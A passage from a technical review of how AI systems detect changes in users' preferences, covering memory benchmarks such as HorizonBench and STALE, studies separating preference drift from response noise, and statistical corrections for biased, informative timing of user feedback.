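Cutting the history from a median of 117,000 tokens to 5,300 did not help either model. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4. Both models therefore had trouble inferring the change even when their input contained all the evidence.

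The result for Gemini 4 is unclear because, in a control on 195 of the questions, an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, almost half as much as stating the change did. The same sentence made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong and chose the outdated preference in a quarter of its answers. Part of its difficulty must therefore come from something other than inferring the change, for example matching a preference to the reply that fits it.

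### Why retrieval and memory tools missed the change

Many assistants search the conversation history for passages that resemble the current request and give only those to the model. On the changed preferences in *HorizonBench*, replacing the full history with ten retrieved messages lowered accuracy for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method.

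The search fails because the message that matters doesn't resemble the request. For example, a message about a restaurant fire has little in common with a request for encouragement before a debate. A standard keyword search found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Two other search methods that compare meanings instead of words selected largely different messages but led to nearly the same accuracy.

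Memory tools that write notes as conversations arrive must infer a changed preference when they write the note. When the restaurant owner mentions the fire, the note will record only the fire unless the tool infers that her taste in encouragement has changed. One such tool, Mem0, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, compared with 19.3% for the same model with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 scored lower using their own notes than using the conversations, although they were instructed to record any preference that had changed.

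Hossain and colleagues also ran their CAPTURE system on the benchmark, without its option to ask the user. It scored 0.78 on revising beliefs, against 0.79 for a simple method that favours recent messages. On resolving contradictions, it scored 0.72 and the simple method scored 0.58. These scores are not comparable with the 52.8% because they are based on different measures.

Two newer designs change what the memory stores. *TransMem* (2026) records each change from one preference to another, because separate snippets may not show that the new preference replaced the old one. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores beliefs about what the user wants now. If a user has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine, it would store the dislike instead of the separate rejections. Both designs still rely on a language model to infer the change correctly.

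### How far to trust the designated answer

The most serious objection to *HorizonBench* is that its users aren't real. A language model generated the restaurant owner's change from preferring stories to preferring plans after certain life events, but a real person might have gone on liking stories. To check whether such changes make sense, *HorizonBench* showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event for 60 questions. A majority chose the designated new preference on 86.7% of the questions, and all three chose it on 70%. Human readers can therefore usually identify the intended change, but this doesn't show that real people would change in the same way.

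The benchmark may also reward assistants that update too readily. Its generator gives each life event only a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on repeated ratings from real people. If that rate is right, an assistant that hears about a promotion should usually keep the old preference or ask about it. An assistant that infers a new preference from every event would do well on the questions about changed preferences but would annoy most real users.

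Filtering lowers the scores below what they would be in ordinary use, because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models all failed. Under the looser filter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. Average accuracy was still lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, and the same was true of the main test without the four tested models that had helped with the filtering. The 52.8% figure is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an assistant misreads a real user.

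A third objection is that several replies might suit the user, while only one counts as correct. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 read one reply at a time and named the preference it was meant to suit, each matched the benchmark's label about 82% of the time, so some labels are debatable. A separate analysis therefore covered only the 42 questions on which all three human readers had agreed. With the full history, the 25 models averaged 29.9% on these questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 scored 76.2%. The sample is small, but it suggests that ambiguous questions account for some of Gemini 4's errors and few of the other models'.

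### Recognising a change without acting on it

Other tests find that a model can recognise outdated information and still use it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario comes with three questions:

- a direct one, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
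- one that takes the old situation for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan;
- an open one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it handled 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the open ones, but only 30% of those that relied on an outdated assumption. When a change in one fact implied a change in another, as with the broken leg, the scores were 69%, 55% and 14%. Many of these scenarios concern circumstances rather than tastes, but users who ask for things in their old style could mislead an assistant in the same way.

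The memory tool LightMem retrieved the newer remark for most questions. But when it recalled an old entry that a new remark undermined, it marked that entry for updating only 3.3% of the time. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, which decides as each remark arrives whether to keep, retire or replace older entries, or mark them as uncertain. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and outdated assumptions. On open requests it scored only 32% and 43%, which matters because most everyday requests are open. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses this weakness by checking whether a draft answer would change if an outdated fact about the user changed, even when the draft never mentions that fact.

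*DynamicMem* (2026), which simulates users over 15 months, attributes over 93% of failures to the memory system rather than the model that answers. If the memory system fails to infer a changed preference when it writes its notes, the answering model receives a wrong note, and the error counts as a memory failure. This result can therefore be consistent with the finding that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 fail even when given the right conversations.

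Changes that users state outright are easier to detect. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users say that an earlier preference no longer applies. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still gave the old preference in 14.8% of its answers, and in 36.7% when that preference was mentioned closer to the question. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, never gave the old preference.

### When to ask

Some histories don't support a single answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 such cases, including 121 in which the user's behaviour keeps reversing. Even when given all the relevant memories, models were better at recognising the conflict than at asking a question that would help settle it. Memory tools often made matters worse by keeping the facts but losing when, or in what context, each one applied.

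In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When a preference was well established, annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When the preference had become uncertain, 82% of choices were for a reply that asked, confirmed or offered alternatives. When new evidence had replaced the old preference, only 26% of choices were for updating straight away, and most of the rest were for one of the more cautious replies. People may therefore not want an assistant to switch silently, even when it has good evidence of a change.

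Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly kept using the old preference. Their replies were suitable 83% of the time for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. Yet when they chose between ready-made replies, they picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time in all three cases. Instructions and examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem, and often made the models' replies more tentative about all preferences, including established ones.

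Training worked better. Dey and colleagues rewarded four smaller models for matching people's choice of strategy in each situation, and 65.5% of replies were suitable, compared with 55.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning. The training relied on simulated conversations with labels showing when each preference became uncertain or changed, but real conversations don't have these labels.

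## How much people's preferences change, and how much is noise

In most tests so far, the users were simulated and a program changed their preferences. A real person's answer may change because of a lasting change in preference, a passing mood or chance. Each of the six approaches assumes a different mix of these causes, so choosing an approach requires knowing how common each cause is.

### Repeating a question after different gaps

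Repeating a question after gaps of different lengths can separate the three causes, because lasting change builds up with time while noise does not. A temporary state such as tiredness usually affects both answers if they come within the hour, but not if they come two weeks apart. Let $D(\Delta)$ be the share of repeated comparisons on which people give a different answer after $\Delta$ weeks. Then roughly

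$$D(\Delta) \approx N + S\,(1-e^{-\Delta/\ell}) + L\Delta,$$

where $N$ comes from noise, $S$ from temporary states that typically last $\ell$ weeks, and $L$ from lasting change per week. The last term is a straight line only while the total change is small.

Suppose people change 24% of their answers when asked the same question again in the same session, 30% after two weeks and 36% after twelve. If temporary states last only a few days, the increase of 6 percentage points between weeks 2 and 12 must come from lasting change, so $L$ is 0.6 percentage points a week.

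| Gap | Changed answers | From noise | From temporary states | From lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 24% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 weeks | 30% | 24 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 12 weeks | 36% | 24 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

After twelve weeks, noise accounts for two thirds of the disagreement and lasting change for a fifth. A researcher with only the twelve-week repeats would see 36% disagreement but couldn't tell how much of it came from each.

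These totals don't show whether the lasting change was gradual or sudden, or how many people changed. The 7.2 points could equally mean that everyone's chance of choosing the concise answer moved by 27 percentage points, or that 29% of people switched from a 75% chance to a 25% chance and nobody else changed. Telling these apart requires many answers from each person.

Many studies repeat their questions after only one interval. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called an answer "slightly better", and in 34 of the 46 others (74%). The weak preferences flipped more often, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts this even if no preference changes.

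People's ratings are somewhat inconsistent even when taste hardly matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Judging by the average changes, every rating that changed moved by one point.

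### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated some questions after both short and longer gaps. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order so that people would not recognise them. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar design with fewer than 50 participants.

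The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Just 132 completed all five. People who drop out may be less consistent than those who return, so the figures may understate how unstable answers are in general.

On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated scenario differed from their usual answer. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These rates measure something different from the 32% disagreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time also gives different answers on 32% of repeats.

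The measure also understates inconsistency, because it counts whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. Someone who tossed a coin each of the six times they saw a scenario would appear to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time, on average.

The published results do not separate noise from change, though the study's design would allow it. The stability formula pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, and neither the paper nor its extended version gives separate figures. The 6–20% therefore combines noise, temporary states and any lasting change. If people contradicted themselves as often within a session as a week later, the whole range would be noise. The researchers have released their data, so others could make the comparison.

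Instability was greater on scenarios that people found difficult, and Keswani and colleagues argue from this that it is more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern for fixed preferences, since people close to indifference often contradict themselves. Instability was also greater among people who weighed more features, which may mean that they were close to indifference more often.

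### Change between sessions

Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Random noise would also make the models disagree, but no more after eight days than after two, so the decline suggests that some people's preferences changed. But the effect is small, since the time gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks. The longest gaps also come mostly from people who stayed for all the sessions, so differences between participants could explain part of the decline.

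The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gives four types.

| Answers to repeats | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then used fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
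| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

The cutoffs are medians, so about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, however little anyone changed. The counts therefore don't estimate how many people changed their preferences.

The results show that no single model suits everyone. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have fixed preferences and a lot of response noise. A mixed model with a personal intercept would suit them, and discounting older answers would only discard useful data. The 196 people with stable answers gradually relied on fewer features. If people usually simplify their judgements as they gain experience, a mixed model or functional data analysis could capture that shared trend, with time measured from each person's first session. But tired participants might simplify too, and Keswani and colleagues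 say that the reason cannot be determined from choices alone.

The evidence on the remaining 153 people is harder to interpret, because the measure of change would rise even for someone with completely fixed preferences. It adds up squared changes in feature weights from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and each session's weights come from just 60 noisy answers. Its 0.74 correlation with session number is therefore weak evidence that these people's preferences shifted strongly over time.

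Prediction errors help show how much of this instability is drift. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable type than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, although that model made more errors for every type.

They also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For networks trained on the first session, the regression in the extended version implies that the error rate rose by about 4 percentage points for the least stable people and about 2 for the most stable between the first ten later questions and the last ten. The least stable people's error rate was already at least 10 points higher at the start, so most of their extra error came from noise or from changes within the first two days.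 With so much noise and so little drift over a week, discounting older answers steeply would probably make predictions worse.

All of this concerns laypeople making hypothetical medical decisions over days. Someone's taste in chatbot answers might be more or less stable than their moral judgement.

### Ratings before and after a life event

The data set released with *HorizonBench* covers a longer period and more ordinary tastes. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, producing 83,024 ratings. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

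The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum change | Share of events with two to five such changes |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
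| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

To interpret these figures, we need to know how much ratings change without an event. The paper reports no immediate retest, which would measure noise, and no comparison with event-free periods.

Noise alone could produce the whole headline figure. Suppose no preference changed, and each rating contained independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of just over one point. Each rating would then move by three points or more about 13% of the time, and two to five of the six ratings would move that much after 17.5% of events.

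The same noise would not produce the rest of the table, however. It would cause two to five changes of at least two points after about 70% of events, more than the 45.7% observed. In the events that met the three-point threshold, an average of 2.6 ratings moved that far, compared with 2.2 expected from independent noise. Large changes were therefore more concentrated in particular events than they would be under uniform noise. This could be because some people really did change several preferences at once, and change-point methods would suit them. But a minority of careless raters would create the same concentration, and a model that lets noise vary between people would suit them better.

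The released data could help decide between these explanations. The researchers excluded delayed and cancelled events from their calculation, but the participants affected had also chosen six preferences and planned something new. If their ratings moved as much as everyone else's, the events caused little of the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because some people may have cancelled a plan when they lost interest in it.

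In later surveys, participants also kept rating preferences linked to earlier events. An analyst could use these ratings to check whether a rating that jumped by three points stayed at its new level, as a change-point model assumes, or returned to the old one. The 17.5% figure is based on only the first two ratings, so it includes temporary changes.

The sample and the choice of questions limit how well the figure applies to chatbot users. Of the 160 participants, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one were under 40. People who rate things for a living might answer more consistently than most users, or more hastily. None of the ratings compared AI answers. Participants had also picked six preferences that they expected the event to affect, so their other preferences probably changed less.

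### Second thoughts about AI answers

Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension, BITE, collected repeated judgements of AI answers. During a two-week trial, it recorded 182 conversations from eight people, who rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. An email on a related topic triggered the second rating.

| Rating | Changed | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
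| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The ratings mostly became less favourable, whereas noise would normally move them up about as often as down. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, the only statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$). This is weak evidence, because it is one significant result from five tests on eight people.

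Noise can also produce changes in only one direction when ratings start at the end of a scale. If someone first gives an answer the top mark for clarity, any change can only be downward. This could explain why all 29 changes in clarity were downward and all 15 in harmfulness were upward. The second questionnaire may also have encouraged people to revise their ratings by asking whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

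One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered their rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. A model that treated the lower rating as drift would estimate that this person had become less trusting in general. The case is better evidence for asking people for another rating after they have used an answer than for any model of how preferences change.

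An evaluator's standards may also shift within minutes. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied data from 50 people who continuously rated an AI agent as it learned simple games, for 5 or 10 minutes per game. They suggest that people reward exploration early on but later penalise it because they come to expect purposeful play. As evidence, they present a plot in which similar clips of the agent's behaviour often received very different ratings.

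The plot doesn't show when each rating was given, so readers can't use it to tell shifting standards from noise. Clips that look alike may also differ in ways that matter to a human. If standards drifted, ratings of similar clips should differ more the further apart in time they were given, and the same data could be used to test this. The proposed remedy is to compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, which is a very short sliding window and makes sense only if standards change that fast.

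### Attitudes over years

For changes over years, the evidence comes mostly from sociologists' surveys. Kiley and Vaisey tested lasting change against settled views with data from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed adults three times at intervals of about two years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1\big].$$

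The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistent people are overall, and $\varphi$ measures how much the recent answer counts relative to the earlier one. Suppose someone answers 2 and then 6 on a seven-point scale. If people's views are settled, $\varphi$ is 0.5 and the prediction is about 4. The prediction approaches 6 if changes in views last, because $\varphi$ then approaches 1.

About 40% of the 183 items showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and for public behaviour such as attending church. It was also more common in opinions on gay rights, at a time when political leaders were changing their own positions on the issue.

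Noise biases this test towards finding settled views, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. If every real change in a population lasted, $\varphi$ would be 1 without noise. But if the noise has the same variance as the differences between people, and lasting change adds a fifth of that variance between interviews, $\varphi$ falls to 0.58. A careful analysis of a large sample can still distinguish 0.58 from 0.5, but with a small sample it may not.

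*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeated the analysis with a method that compares how well each model fits all three answers. Across 536 combinations of question and survey panel, the settled-views model fitted better in 71% and the lasting-change model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The lasting-change model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that durable changes in attitude are rare and seem to follow major public events. A change-point method that pools data from many users would work well for such events.

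Neither method estimates how many people change, or by how much. A few people who change a lot can make the result favor lasting change, and many who change slightly may go undetected. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* therefore measures the size of the change. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that change within people is common but generally small. However, the General Social Survey followed each person for only four years, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* points to changes after major life events in longer panels.

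Overall, the surveys favour a model in which each person has their own level and moves temporarily away from it. Two such models are a mixed model with a term for temporary states and a Gaussian process whose kernel is the sum of a constant and a Matérn kernel. A pure random walk fits badly over such periods. At the speed assumed in the worked example, it would typically move a person's log-odds by 2.7 in two years, enough to take them from indifference to a 94% probability of preferring one side.

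Political and social attitudes may be a poor guide to preferences about chatbots, though. Most adults have had decades to form a view on religion or gun control, but only a few years to decide how they like an AI system to answer. Their preferences about chatbots may still be forming, and lasting change may be more common until they settle.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would combine the kidney study's same-session repeats with the longer schedule of the *HorizonBench* surveys. Participants would compare pairs of AI answers, then repeat the comparisons with unchanged wording later in the same session, after two weeks and after twelve weeks. Other questions would separate the repeats, and the order would vary, so that participants could not simply remember their choices.

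About 1,000 repeated comparisons at each gap would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of changed answers from 24% to 30%, or from 30% to 36%. The study would need several hundred people to supply these, rather than a hundred people repeating ten comparisons each, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The study could also distinguish sudden from gradual change by asking each participant to make 20 comparisons between concise and detailed answers every two weeks. If a participant switched from choosing the concise answer 75% of the time to 25% between consecutive surveys, the difference would be 3.7 standard errors. A steady decline of the same size over twelve weeks would lower the share by only about 8 percentage points per survey. Later surveys would show whether people who switched kept their new preference.

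Participants would also report life events, including plans that fell through, so that the researchers could compare periods with and without these events. The researchers would choose the survey dates at random and pay people to answer even when they had nothing to complain about, because in ordinary use people decide when to give feedback, and that decision may depend on how satisfied they are.

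## When the timing of feedback carries information

Suppose 70% of conversations with a chatbot satisfy the user, and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, compared with 1% of satisfied users. Out of 10,000 conversations, the developer receives 70 positive ratings and 90 negative ones, so only 44% of the feedback is positive. Collecting more of the same feedback would not correct this, because a million conversations would give the same 44%.

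Most of the trajectory methods described so far take the dates of feedback as given and model only the answers. This can go wrong when timing is *informative*, meaning that when or whether people give feedback depends on what they would say. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, distinguish three cases for patients' visits to a doctor, and the same cases apply to feedback:

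- *Unrelated timing.* The moment of feedback has nothing to do with the person's preference. A survey sent on random dates comes close, if everyone answers it.
- *History-driven timing.* The chance of feedback depends on what the system has already recorded, such as an earlier complaint, but not otherwise on the current preference. Doctors create this pattern when they ask patients with bad test results to come back sooner.
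- *Preference-driven timing.* The chance of feedback depends on the current preference even after allowing for everything on record. Patients who visit because they feel ill today create this pattern, and so do users who rate an answer because it annoyed them.

Mixed models can often handle history-driven timing. In one simulation by Gasparini and colleagues, the timing of visits depended on each patient's treatment and previous measurement, and an ordinary mixed model still estimated the treatment's effect with almost no bias. Preference-driven timing is harder to correct for, because the information needed is missing whenever someone gives no feedback.

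### Drift from a redesigned button

Let $p$ be the true share of satisfied users and $\kappa$ the number of times more likely a dissatisfied user is to respond. The log-odds of a positive rating in the feedback are then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\kappa.$$

With $\kappa = 3$, the feedback understates the log-odds by 1.1. If $\kappa$ never changes, the error is the same on every date, so the estimated trajectory has the wrong level but the right shape. A developer who only wants to know whether satisfaction is rising or falling could still use the estimate.

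A change in $\kappa$ can look like a change in satisfaction. Suppose the developer makes the feedback button easier to reach. Dissatisfied users were already willing to look for it, so they still respond 3% of the time, but the rate among satisfied users doubles to 2%. The next 10,000 conversations bring 140 positive ratings and 90 negative ones. The positive share rises from 44% to 61%, although satisfaction is still 70%. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so a change-point method would probably report a sudden improvement on the day of the redesign. Following the same people can reveal a change in who responds, but it would not help here, because each user may click more readily than before.

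Real ratings sometimes jump like this. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, a study of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, describes an abrupt shift in early 2004, when the average rating rose from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. A change in the site or in how people used the stars is a more likely explanation than half a million customers starting to like films more in the same few weeks.

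A change in what people use a chatbot for can have the same effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users move from one use to another, the overall ratio changes even if nobody's satisfaction does. Within a conversation, users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but give one to the final answer, or to a flattering message at the end. A model trained on these ratings may learn that people dislike clarifying questions.

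### Complaints are plentiful and praise is scarce

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that those who give it often hold extreme opinions. They therefore use what users write in the conversation. Among 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, 11.96% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5.04% contained signs of satisfaction.

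These counts alone don't determine $\kappa$. Dissatisfied users were about 5.5 times as likely as satisfied users to show their feelings if 70% of the conversations were satisfying, but about equally likely if only 30% were. The labels are also indirect. GPT-4 assigned them using criteria it had learned from conversations with thumbs ratings, so any bias in who gives those ratings may have carried over to the labels.

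Complaints are still useful for improving answers. Wang and colleagues trained models with DPO, using the answer a user had complained about as the rejected one and the model's own new attempt as the preferred one. Training on this real-world data raised scores on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, by about 6% over the original models. But a system that learns mainly from complaints or users' corrections gets much more information about its failures than about how common they are.

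### Weighting answers by how likely they were

*Inverse-intensity weighting* corrects for history-driven timing. The intensity is the rate at which a person gives feedback at a given moment. The method has three steps.

1. **Model the rate of response.** For each person $i$, let $Z_i(t)$ be the recorded history that might affect the rate at time $t$, such as the last rating and the number of recent sessions. A common model is $\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{a^{\top}Z_i(t)}$, where $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline that everyone shares and the data determine $a$.
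2. **Weight each answer by the inverse.** An answer gets the weight $e^{-a^{\top}Z_i(t)}$. Someone who was three times as likely to respond counts a third as much. The shared baseline can stay out of the weights.
3. **Fit the trajectory.** Use the weighted answers to estimate the population's average curve.

The weights work because they are inversely proportional to the response rate. When the response rate doubles, people give twice as many answers on average, but each answer gets half the weight. Every moment therefore counts equally on average, however likely people are to respond.

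In the opening example, the rates are 1% and 3%, so the ideal weights are 100 and about 33. These weights turn 70 positive and 90 negative ratings into 7,000 and 3,000, which recovers the true 70%. But the developer can't calculate them, because the system has no record of whether a silent user was satisfied.

The developer needs a recorded stand-in for satisfaction. Suppose users rephrase their question in 80% of dissatisfying conversations and 10% of satisfying ones.

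| | Conversations | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Response rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question rephrased | 3,100 | 7 | 72 | 2.5% | 39 |
| Not rephrased | 6,900 | 63 | 18 | 1.2% | 85 |

The weighted positive share is 56%, which closes about half of the gap between 44% and 70%. The rest of the gap remains because, within each row, dissatisfied users are still three times as likely to respond as satisfied users.

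*On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the method. The recorded history must account for any link between current preferences and the timing of feedback, and the model of the response rate must be correct. People must not leave for reasons related to their preferences. The history must also be known at every moment when someone could have responded, not only when they did. This last condition is easier to meet for a chatbot, which can log every session, than for a clinic that knows nothing about patients between visits.

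### Trying other assumptions

Existing feedback can't show that the recorded history is sufficient, because checking this would require the answers that people didn't give. *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (Yiu and Su, 2023) therefore adds a *sensitivity parameter* $\phi$, which describes how strongly the current outcome affects the rate of response beyond the recorded history. The analyst chooses several plausible values, adjusts the weights for each and sees how much the conclusion changes. With $\phi = 0$, the method reduces to ordinary inverse-intensity weighting.

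In the example, $e^{\phi}$ is how many times more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied users in the same row of the table:

| Assumed ratio | Estimated share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 (true value) | 70% |
| 5 | 75% |

The same reasoning applies to the user with 24 comparisons, whose choices went from 75% concise to 25%. For timing alone to explain this, the user would have to start out three times as likely to answer when they wanted brevity as when they wanted detail, and end up with the reverse. That ninefold change seems implausible. But the estimate was already imprecise, and a change of only 1.4-fold would bring the lower end of its 95% interval to zero.

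*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts a prior on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones, instead of trying one ratio at a time. In its simulation of biased feedback on 10,232 chatbot answers, 62.5% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the feedback was positive. Inverse weighting by topic raised the estimated share of good answers to 38%. Under a prior that dissatisfied users were typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond, the estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72%. A model without this prior gave 36% and predicted the observed feedback almost equally well, so the improvement came from the prior rather than the data.

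The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, the prior made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the raw share. A dashboard shows the ratio of negative to positive ratings, which depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who responds. For the same reason, the counts from *DRIFT* were compatible with a response ratio of 1 or 5.5. This is evidence against Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that operators can read the necessary facts off any feedback channel.

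### Modelling timing and preferences together

A lack of ratings can itself be evidence of how satisfied a user is. At the rates in the example, a user whose satisfaction stays the same for 100 conversations has a 37% chance of giving no ratings if satisfied and a 5% chance if dissatisfied. If both states were equally likely beforehand, seeing no ratings raises the probability that the user is satisfied to about 88%. A filter that models only the values of the ratings would get no information from those 100 conversations.

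A *joint model* uses this evidence by estimating the rate of response and the preference together. In the version that Gasparini and colleagues describe, a hidden personal trait $u_i$ affects both. Adapted to preferences, it would be

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{a^{\top}Z_i(t) + u_i}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \text{population trend} + c\,u_i + v_i.$$

The term $v_i$ covers personal differences unrelated to timing. If $\theta_i$ measures satisfaction and $c$ is negative, people who respond more often tend to be less satisfied. If $c$ is zero, timing carries no information about the personal level.

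Gasparini and colleagues compared five methods on simulated groups of 200 patients. When a hidden trait affected both visits and outcomes, the joint model did best, as expected, since they had used the same model to generate the data. An ordinary mixed model came second overall. It underestimated the treatment's effect but had little bias in the trend over time. Inverse-intensity weighting was biased because the hidden trait was unrecorded. Adding each patient's total number of visits to a mixed model gave the worst results. When timing was uninformative, all five methods worked well, so modelling it unnecessarily did little harm.

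However, the trait $u_i$ never changes, so it can represent someone who is always critical and always rates, but not someone who rates only on bad days. Modeling feedback that follows passing annoyance would require a trait that changes over time, which is hard to estimate from a few answers per person.

Feedback can also be missing for different reasons. In *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes*, Du, Shi and Mukherjee (2025) build a model with one part for whether a patient visits, one for whether the doctor orders a glucose test and one for the glucose level. Among 26,442 patients, 90.5% had at least one visit but only 40.8% had a glucose measurement. In their simulations, the model gave unbiased results when both visits and tests were informative, while existing methods failed. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to separate users who didn't open it from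 users who opened it and didn't rate anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the absence of a positive signal does not imply dislike.

### When users leave

Dropout is informative when people leave because of the views they would have reported. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied at first, and over three months 40% of the dissatisfied users leave but only 10% of the satisfied ones do. Even if nobody's view changes, satisfaction among the remaining users rises to 78%, which overestimates satisfaction among the original users.

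In *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data*, Stefan and Pullenayegum (2025) extend the weights to correct for people leaving the study. They estimate each person's probability of still being in the study from their earlier answers and other records, then divide the inverse-intensity weight by that probability, so people who stayed but resemble those who left count for more.

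In their simulations, the bias of this method shrank towards zero as the sample grew, while it persisted for methods that ignored why people left. But small samples were a problem. With 200 people, mild dependence and 20% informative dropout, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. With strong dependence and 80% dropout, they contained it 69% of the time, and resampling the data to calculate the intervals raised this to 78%. A few people with very large weights dominated the estimates. Tompkins and colleagues had found in simulations that a similar correction failed. Stefan and Pullenayegum suspect that this was because dropout in those simulations did not depend on anything that changed over time.

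The method also requires the date each user left, but users rarely announce it. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest treating people as gone after a fixed period of silence. A 30-day limit would have counted the user with 24 comparisons as gone on day 42, four weeks before they came back with different preferences.

### Choosing the dates

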